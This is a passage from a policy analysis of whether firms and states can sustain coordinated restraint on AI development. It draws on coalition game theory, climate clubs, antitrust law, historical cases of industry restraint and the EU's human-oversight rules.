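The stability test assumes that a firm thinks only one step ahead. Suppose one member leaves a coalition of ten. The remaining nine gain 0.215 each, but each would gain 0.231 outside a coalition of five, so firms keep leaving until five remain. The firm that left first ends up with 0.231, less than the 0.262 it gained as a member. If every firm foresees this, the ten stay together and secure 77% of the possible gain. A coalition of thirteen still doesn't hold, because a firm that left would end up outside a coalition of ten and gain 0.462.

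Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis, among other economists, have found that stable treaties can be larger when countries are farsighted in this way. But this requires each firm to work out the whole chain of departures and trust the others to do the same. A manager who expects the remaining nine to stay would leave.

A minimum-participation clause makes the same threat explicit. If an agreement takes effect only when all thirteen firms sign, a firm that refuses gets nothing, and one that signs gets 0.4. But if one firm refused, the other twelve would gain 0.354 each by going ahead without it, so that firm may not believe they would abandon the agreement. The clause also controls only whether an agreement starts, so a firm could sign and leave later.

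Members can also pay outsiders to join. Another firm's restraint is worth 0.231 to the five founders together, while joining lowers that firm's own payoff by 0.154. The founders could pay all eight outsiders to hold back and still have 0.615 left to share. Carraro and Siniscalco showed that such payments can enlarge a coalition, but only if some members commit to staying. Without that commitment, each founder would prefer to leave and let the others pay.

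### Tariffs on outsiders

A club penalty, which coalition members impose on outsiders, gives outsiders a reason to join even if no one pays them to. In the thirteen-firm game, any penalty above 0.154 is enough.

If all thirteen firms are in one country, its government can charge every firm that delegates, so the firms don't need to form a club. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend such a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm the firm causes its rivals. In their illustrative case with thirteen firms, the tax is 32% of a wage. A tax authority can get information that rival firms can't, because it can demand payroll records and audit purchases.

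No government can tax all states, so in *Climate Clubs* (2015) the economist William Nordhaus proposed using tariffs. Club members adopt a target carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. A country that stays out avoids the cost of cutting its emissions but pays the tariff whenever it sells to members.

Nordhaus simulated this with the world divided into 15 regions, four target carbon prices and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, almost no regions joined the club. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, this took a tariff of about 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff didn't bring everyone in. The cost of cutting emissions rises roughly with the square of the carbon price, so doubling the target price makes membership about four times as expensive. Such clubs can therefore sustain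 moderate restraint much more easily than drastic restraint.

The penalty also grows with the number of members who impose it. Suppose each member's trade barriers cost an outsider 0.02. With five members, a firm loses 0.10 by staying out, which is less than the 0.154 it would lose by joining. With eight, it would lose 0.16 by staying out, so it joins, and the penalty rises for those still outside. A club that starts with five members may therefore stay at five, while one that reaches eight can grow to thirteen.

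### CFCs and carbon at the border

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty with a club penalty. Its parties agreed to stop importing CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. They later extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would gradually have lost its suppliers and customers. The treaty also had a minimum-participation clause, under which it took effect only once at least eleven countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

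By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett credits much of this to the trade provisions, which made staying out expensive, and points out that the parties hardly ever had to use them, as one would expect if the threat worked. But joining was also becoming cheaper, because a fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries' costs and the companies that made CFCs had begun to develop substitutes.

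The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is much milder. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign government that introduces its own carbon price can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Nordhaus found such duties too weak to build a large club, because only a small part of a country's emissions comes from making goods for export.

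Other countries show early signs of imitating the EU. Turkey passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, China extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Britain plans a border charge from 2027. Nobody can say how much of this is due to the EU, since China had been planning its extension for years. India has objected strongly to the EU's border charge, and Russia has filed a complaint about it at the World Trade Organization. Importers don't begin buying certificates to cover the charge until February 2027, so it is too early to judge its full effect.

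### Market access and chips

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar club for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries that enforced agreed safety standards, rather than certifying individual companies. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues compare this to civil aviation, where a country that fails international safety audits can lose access to foreign airports.

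Restricting access to chips is probably the stronger penalty because chips have so few suppliers. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate chip access, export controls and safety standards, according to saanyaojha in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. Zvi writes that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip controls in his November essay.

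But a penalty enlarges a club only if outsiders can escape it by joining. In the November essay, Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls may preserve an American lead, but they give China no reason to join because it would face them whether or not it held back. The certification proposal does give countries a reason to join, because those that met the standards could buy chips.

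The United States might still refuse that trade, because chips that China bought as a member would also be useful if it later left. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with a coalition led by the United States and China rather than a club of democracies. The coalition would cap the computing power used in training and track chips to verify compliance, while leaving present AI applications available.

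### Retaliation, detection and rival blocs

Penalties also hurt the members that impose them. A country that refuses to sell chips loses the revenue, and one that bans foreign AI may have to use a worse or more expensive system. Outsiders will doubt the threat if carrying it out would hurt members more than it helps them, or if the leading member won't restrain its own companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The United States therefore had little credibility in 2026 to threaten others with penalties for developing AI too fast.

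Nordhaus's simulations leave out retaliation, and he proposed changing trade law to forbid it. No such rule protects a coalition on AI, and a large outsider can impose penalties of its own. In October 2025, for example, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets, then suspended them for a year after a deal with the United States.

Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning goods made with, but not containing, CFCs because they couldn't reliably identify them. Insurance policies and software likewise carry no trace of the AI systems that helped produce them. Chip restrictions are easier to check because chips are physical objects, although people can smuggle them and foreign customers can rent computing power remotely.

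Inspectors could look inside data centres instead, but War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that each additional check may reveal valuable secrets, while measures to protect those secrets leave more doubt about compliance. Better AI helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them infer things they weren't supposed to learn. Countries that distrust each other may therefore both demand more inspection and resist it.

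A club's penalties can also push outsiders to cooperate with each other. In the example where eight members impose a penalty of 0.16, an outsider that recovers just 0.02 through trade with other outsiders no longer gains by joining. China has the market and the chipmakers to offer such an alternative, though an inferior one, and in July 2025 it proposed its own world AI organisation. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's September plan as a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily*, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called it a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. That complaint would be weaker if China had helped to write the rules and could join on the same terms as everyone else.

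### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

States can agree to limit what they produce because no competition authority has power over them. American companies that do so may break the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat an agreement between competitors simply to restrict output as illegal whatever their reasons, but if the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

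If several laboratories promised to slow down together, a court could apply the stricter antitrust test to their agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would treat laboratories quite differently if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

A professional society of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this safety defence, holding that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Economists make the same claim when they describe AI competition as a delegation dilemma.

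The four customers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026 rely on the same principle. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States, and say these subscribers will get less for their money if the models improve more slowly.

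According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the heads of the other three companies publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it, and that senior employees had signed the July statement about the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

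That last concession weakens their case, because the July statement was addressed to the government. Public support for an essay also falls well short of an agreement on how much to slow down. A specific deal, such as a promise by all four companies to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, would be much easier to challenge under antitrust law. Winning plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Antitrust law may therefore penalise companies for joining a coalition, which is the opposite of how a climate club works.

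Competition law also limits how companies can punish outsiders. If the leading laboratories agreed not to buy from a cloud provider that served a reckless rival, they could face a further claim for organising a boycott.

In September, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or to issue what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, CBS News reports. Altman replied that companies could begin without an exemption. Some of the work doesn't need one because, as Holland & Knight point out, a laboratory can admit outside evaluators on its own. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like laboratories to design ways of coordinating before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers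 urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Having laboratories go first carries the greatest legal risk.

A law that applied to every frontier company would avoid most of these difficulties. Amodei wrote in September that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. His November proposals would let the authorities extend the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and block the training or release of a model whose safety hadn't kept up with its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he thinks self-regulation can't be enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Compulsory rules would prevent American companies from staying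 outside the coalition.

Critics reply that a cartel would want the same thing. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the proposal as a familiar way to raise rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, far more than a small company could afford. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, according to Diario TI, but the rules could still be expensive for a company just reaching the frontier. If the government paid for the evaluators, or charged companies in proportion to their revenue, a newcomer would face the same limits as Anthropic without needing its budget.

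## In which industries did restraint by dominant producers hold?

The customers who sued the AI laboratories in September 2026 accuse them of agreeing not to compete. Economists have studied hundreds of such agreements in other industries, and their findings are the best systematic evidence on how long competing firms can hold back together. Firms have also held back for other reasons, such as protecting a forest or heading off a law. Nobody has collected those cases as thoroughly, so we look at them one by one.

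### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, but many collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel operated for about a hundred years before it first broke down. An average of about five years isn't bad by business standards, since over 60% of new American firms in one long-running data set left their industry within five years.

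Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and quarrels among members each end more cartels than secret undercutting does. High prices attract the competitors, and members quarrel over new terms when conditions change. Quarrels sometimes become rarer as members gain experience, while the threat from newcomers grows. Members do also secretly undercut each other, which the economist George Stigler argued in 1964 would make cartels fail.

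Successful cartels put more effort into monitoring their members, for example by selling through a joint office, than into punishing them. In a later study, *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for dealing with changes in demand, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheats.

The number of members in a cartel matters less than Olson's theory might suggest. In one American sample, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. The larger cartels may have lasted longer because large cartels usually rely on a trade association. Several studies found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market.

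Cartels are in one way an easy test of whether firms can hold back, because their members profit from it. A cement maker that cuts its output sells the rest at a higher price, while a firm that holds back to protect the public may earn nothing for it. Cartels are a hard test in other ways, because undercutting one can be extremely profitable, and members of illegal cartels have to hide from the authorities as well as watch each other. Long-lived cartels therefore show that rivals can organise restraint, but not that they would do so mainly for other people's benefit.

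### Sixty years without spirits on the air

American distillers kept their advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required it. This saved them money as long as none of them advertised, and it made Congress less likely to restrict liquor advertising, which was a real worry so soon after Prohibition. Anyone with a television could spot a violation. Broadcasters also had a code against spirits advertisements until an antitrust case led them to abandon it in the early 1980s.

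But beer and wine makers had made no such promise and advertised freely. Sales of spirits fell by more than a quarter between 1980 and the mid-1990s, though probably more because of changing tastes than advertising. In June 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, advertised its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. It argued that a standard serving of spirits contains no more alcohol than a beer. The distillers' trade association didn't punish Seagram, and that November it lifted the ban for everyone.

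Part of the restraint outlived the distillers' agreement because a few broadcasters, the big national networks, went on refusing spirits advertisements. NBC began accepting them in December 2001 but stopped within months after protests.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. Two months later, trade associations whose members bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy promised not to buy any grown on newly cleared land. They meant the ban to last two years, but kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. The final version covered land cleared after July 2008.

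Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, used satellite data to estimate the moratorium's effect. Deforestation was falling anyway, partly because the government had tightened enforcement, so they compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, before and after 2006, both in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium didn't apply. They attribute to the moratorium a 35% reduction in deforestation on suitable Amazon land, or about 18,000 square kilometres over ten years. The margin of error is wide, at 9,000 square kilometres either way.

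The moratorium worked only where someone could check compliance. Deforestation fell most where inspectors monitored the land and farmers had entered their property in a public register. It didn't fall significantly where there was neither monitoring nor registration. The traders relied on the government's satellite system and land register to check compliance, so enforcement of their voluntary agreement was partly public.

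Holding back also cost little, because farmers could plant soy on old cattle pasture. The Amazon's soy area more than tripled during the moratorium. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside the moratorium area and nearby.

It is less certain how much deforestation moved elsewhere. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that deforestation had increased just across the border in the Cerrado or in unmonitored parts of the Amazon, but their method couldn't detect more distant effects. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) simulated world markets instead. In its model, the moratorium saved 409,000 hectares of Amazon forest between 2011 and 2016, but extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 53% of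 this and clearing abroad offset about 3%, leaving a net saving of 180,000 hectares. Before leakage, the modelled saving was 82,000 hectares a year, compared with about 180,000 a year in the satellite study.

In the Cerrado, seven companies that handled 66% of the region's soy had also adopted zero-deforestation commitments, but none appeared to have fully carried them out, according to a study summarised by TABLE, a platform for research on food systems. In a 2018 case study, the forest programme PROFOR considered a Cerrado moratorium less likely to succeed, partly because farmers there could still legally clear much more land and so had more to give up.

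The Amazon soy moratorium ended because of a change in state tax law, not because of cheating or a new competitor. Brazilian law lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land, and many resented buyers who refused soy from land they had cleared legally. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed a law that, from 1 January 2026, took tax breaks away from companies with stricter environmental rules than the state's own. The trade association Abiove and major traders withdrew within days (Reuters, *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact*, 2026). Companies could have stayed and given up the tax breaks, but by July the moratorium's website listed no signatories (Mongabay, *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest*, 2026).

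In August, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium had been constitutional but that the states could withhold the tax breaks (AP, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, 2026). Abiove's president said its members were unlikely to rejoin (El Destape, *La justicia de Brasil respalda las leyes que congelaron un pacto*). Rausch and colleagues expect an extra 1.4 million (±0.67 million) hectares of deforestation over ten years. Some of them work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace, which helped run the moratorium and defended it in court, so independent estimates would be welcome.

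### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer.

DuPont promised to hold back later, based on evidence that it would judge for itself. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, since customers wouldn't pay several times as much for them while CFCs remained legal. If DuPont alone had stopped making CFCs, its competitors could have supplied many of its customers with an identical product.

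In 1986 DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions discouraged countries from staying out. But in early March 1988 the company's chairman still refused to honour the 1975 promise when three senators asked him to. Later that month a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning worldwide, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

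James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont backed regulation of CFCs partly because it expected to profit from selling the substitutes. That seems likely, but the timing suggests the scientific findings mattered too. Once all the major producers faced the same limits, restraint became easy enough that DuPont planned to stop making CFCs a year before the American deadline. The US Environmental Protection Agency asked it to continue so that owners of older cars could refill their air conditioning.

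### Companies that check orders for DNA

Firms that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone building a dangerous virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist showed how little some of them checked by having a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to his home. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen customers and the sequences they order. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

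Members have kept the agreement going since then, although checking orders takes staff time and impatient customers may go to a competitor. Unlike a laboratory that stops training models, a DNA company that screens can still sell to nearly all its customers. It also has a strong interest in not supplying a terrorist.

Outsiders can't tell how carefully a company screens unless they test it. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a test approved by the FBI. Some suppliers don't belong to the consortium, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

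Governments mostly offered guidance. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### Banks and facial recognition

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021, also covered much of its market. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). The banks promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. But each set its own targets, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a particular loan broke the promise. A company that was refused a loan could go to another bank or sell bonds.

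There is little sign that the alliance restrained anyone. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, uses European lending data to compare banks with net-zero commitments to other banks. The committed banks did not cut lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted any more than the others did.

Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025) reports that large American banks began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024 because they feared antitrust lawsuits, and that more left after Trump took office. The alliance loosened its requirements to keep the rest, but its members voted to close it in October 2025. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law. Staying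 had become a legal and political risk, and the banks lost little by leaving.

Three technology companies held back from selling facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon banned police from using its system for a year, and in 2021 extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law regulating it.

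These promises lasted longer than many cartels, with some disputed exceptions. In 2023 *The Verge* reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to supply the British government with a biometric system that included facial recognition. IBM replied that this wasn't general-purpose technology. In early 2024 a US Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's software, though Amazon denied breaking its promise.

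The larger weakness was that none of the three dominated sales to the police, and specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling. Clearview told the *New York Times* in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its system in the previous year. In 2023 its head told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches. Amazon and Microsoft may have kept their word without greatly reducing police use of facial recognition.

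### Google before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot years before such systems were widely known. It described Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but allowed the public only limited demonstrations. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that two of the researchers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted a release and left to found their own chatbot company.

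OpenAI, a far smaller company than Google, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff at a meeting soon afterwards that the company had to be more conservative than a start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

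Safety was only one of Google's reasons for waiting. A chatbot that answers questions directly could also reduce clicks on search advertisements, which provided most of Google's income. Google's leaders later gave different accounts. Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have released a chatbot a few months later anyway. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the same year that the company had invested too little in the technology and been too scared to release it, because chatbots say foolish things. Google's dominance in search gave it no power to keep chatbots off the market. OpenAI had built ChatGPT using an approach that Google's researchers published in 2017.

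### Conditions that recur

| Case | Share of the market | Violations visible? | Rivals and substitutes | Outside enforcement | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers | Most US spirits | Yes | Beer and wine | Broadcasters, threat of a law | 1936–1996 | Falling sales, then Seagram |
| Soy traders | About 90% of Amazon soy | Yes, by satellite | Few other buyers | Public monitoring, boycott threat | 2006–2026 | State tax law |
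| DuPont, before 1987 | About 25% of CFCs | Partly | Other CFC makers | US spray ban only | Never stopped alone | – |
| CFC makers, after 1987 | Nearly all | Mostly | New substitutes | Treaty and national laws | Until the phase-out was complete | – |
| DNA suppliers | About 80%, by their own count | Only by testing | Non-members, desktop machines | Mostly guidance | Since 2009 | Continues |
| Banks | Over 40% of assets | Hardly | Other lenders, bonds | None | 2021–2025 | Legal and political pressure |
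| Facial recognition | Small share of police sales | Partly | Specialist firms | Some local bans | Since 2020 | Partly continues |
| Google | About 90% of search | Yes | OpenAI | None | About 2020–2023 | ChatGPT |

Restraint changed a whole industry's behavior in three of these cases: the distillers, the soy traders, and the CFC makers once a treaty bound them. In each case, the participants covered nearly all of the market, and others could see most violations. The participants also kept a profitable business, since distillers could advertise in magazines, traders could buy soy grown on old pasture, and CFC makers could sell new refrigerants.

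Restraint failed for different reasons. The three facial-recognition companies had too little of the market, and the banks had neither a common limit nor a good way to check compliance with one. Google's restraint depended on nobody else releasing a good chatbot. The Cerrado traders had two thirds of the market and still largely failed to act, so market share alone wasn't enough.

None of these agreements ended because of secret cheating, which fits the evidence on cartels. Competition from outside the agreement mattered for the distillers and Google. But governments ended the soy agreement and helped to end the banking alliance by making restraint more expensive. The models of AI competition mostly leave out this danger. Outside pressure can also support restraint. According to Rausch and colleagues, the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law in June 2026 as one reason for a 25%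 tariff on Brazil.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* claims that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back". The soy traders and distillers held back for decades, though they gave up little. Frontier AI laboratories are about as concentrated as the soy traders were, but a training run is much harder to see than a soy field, and the laboratories would give up far more in a long pause than in the brief ones of 2026. Screening customers for dangerous requests is closer to what DNA suppliers do, and laboratories could probably sustain it for longer than a pause.

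These cases can't establish a general rule, because people remember conspicuous successes and failures, while promises that a few firms made and quietly forgot leave little record. The evidence on cartels has a similar problem. Many of the samples come from prosecutions, and cartels that were never caught may behave differently. Monitoring may also seem more important than it is, because researchers can't easily show that restraint worked where nobody was watching. A fairer test would be to list every promise of restraint that firms made in a given period and track what happened to each.

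## Do one large jurisdiction's human-oversight rules spread to others?

The soy traders and distillers held back voluntarily, but a government can order every firm that operates in its territory to keep a human in charge, so that none loses business to a domestic rival that delegates to AI. The order has no force abroad, but firms may follow it there anyway, or other governments may copy it. One jurisdiction could then reduce delegation elsewhere without negotiating with anyone.

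Regulatory spillover is the effect of one jurisdiction's rules on products or laws elsewhere. Most of the research concerns the European Union, and it suggests that design features spread much more easily than a duty to pay human reviewers. Experiments also suggest that reviewers often miss the errors they are supposed to catch.

### Why firms follow European rules elsewhere

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), which gave this kind of spillover its name, argues that market forces are enough to spread EU rules abroad. A company that sells in the EU must follow EU rules or give up a very large market. If it stays, it can either sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for the rest of the world. When selling a single version is cheaper, the company follows the EU rule worldwide, even though no other government requires it.

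For one jurisdiction's rules to spread to others, its market must be too big for companies to leave, its regulator must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The people the rules protect must also be unlikely to move away, which is true of consumers but less so of investors. Making separate versions of a product for different markets must cost more than making one. Unlike the members of a climate club, the EU doesn't have to threaten anyone with tariffs.

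*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls this a de facto effect and distinguishes it from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. Governments may do so because they think the European law is good, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, or because they want easier trade with Europe. A company that already follows the European rule at home may also lobby for a similar law there, so that its local competitors bear the same costs.

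### What the EU requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a bank refusing a loan by computer. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

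A firm might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

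These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can observe how companies respond to a binding Article 14. The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The National Law Review (2026) explains that stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

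### A stop button is easier to export than a reviewer

The European market is large, its consumers can't easily leave, and few other places have rules as strict. The postponement makes enforcement less certain, but the biggest doubt is whether companies would find it cheaper to follow the oversight rules everywhere than only in Europe.

Suppose a company sells hiring software worldwide and handles a million applications a year outside the EU. European law requires it to add a screen that explains each ranking and lets the user override it. The company also has staff who read each application for three minutes at €30 an hour, or €1.50 per application. With invented figures for the other costs, its choice looks like this:

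| What the company adds for Europe | Yearly cost of extending it worldwide | Yearly cost of confining it to Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and override screen | €0.1 million | €1 million, for a second version of the software |
| Staff who read applications | €1.5 million | €0.05 million, for sorting applications by country |

The company would use the new screen everywhere but human readers only in Europe. It would extend human reading to the rest of the world only if it received fewer than about 33,000 applications a year there, or if customers there would pay for it.

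Siegmann and Anderljung expect oversight to require extra staff in every market where a firm provides it, and they think a firm could meet some oversight duties through shallow changes made only for the EU. Content moderation has a comparable cost, because a larger customer base needs more moderators. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators, according to a 2021 report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite.

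The AI Act also assigns the two costs to different organisations. The software's developer has to design it for oversight, and the employer that uses it has to provide the overseer. An employer in Ohio that recruits only Americans may therefore get the European design with its override button but have no duty to pay anyone to use the button.

### The 2022 forecast and what followed

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast on the 2021 draft of the AI Act. They thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act, especially for medical devices, because manufacturers usually make one product for the world and would have to repeat expensive studies if they changed it. They were less sure about software for managing workers. They expected little effect where markets are mostly national, as in credit scoring, or where governments are the users, as in policing and border control. The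 requirements they considered most likely to spread included risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not human oversight.

They also warned that companies might launch products elsewhere first. Companies have done this repeatedly, though mostly because of other European laws. Google opened Bard to Europeans in July 2023, almost four months after its first release, following questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing competition rules. Meta delayed its assistant in Europe until March 2025 after a privacy dispute, then launched it with fewer functions than in the United States.

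These delays show that large companies can treat Europe separately when they want to, though none of them concerned human oversight. Siegmann and Anderljung give the earlier example of Tesla, which used a software update to reduce the functions of its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Rules about how a company develops its models may spread more easily, because a laboratory that documents and tests a model for Europe has largely done the work for other markets too. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused. But the leading laboratories already had safety frameworks, so we can't tell from their signatures how much the code changed their practices.

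### Websites outside the EU after the GDPR

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) provides the best measurement of spillover from a comparable law, the GDPR. It tracks 110,706 websites from May 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, to November 2018, six months after. When someone opens a web page, it often contacts other companies' servers, for instance to load advertisements or count visitors. These third-party requests can pass on personal data, and some also place cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same device later.

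The GDPR covers websites based in the EU and websites elsewhere that target people in the EU. It doesn't cover a website outside the EU whose audience is also outside. Peukert and colleagues estimated how much each group changed immediately after the law took effect:

| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Third-party domains contacted | Those that place cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU website, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
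| EU website, other audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Other website, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Other website, other audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites that the law didn't cover therefore changed about 30% as much as those with the strongest connection to Europe, but this effect faded quickly. By November 2018 the websites not covered were contacting far more third-party domains than just before the law, in line with a long upward trend. Their cookie use was back to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, at about the time Safari and Firefox began blocking many such cookies.

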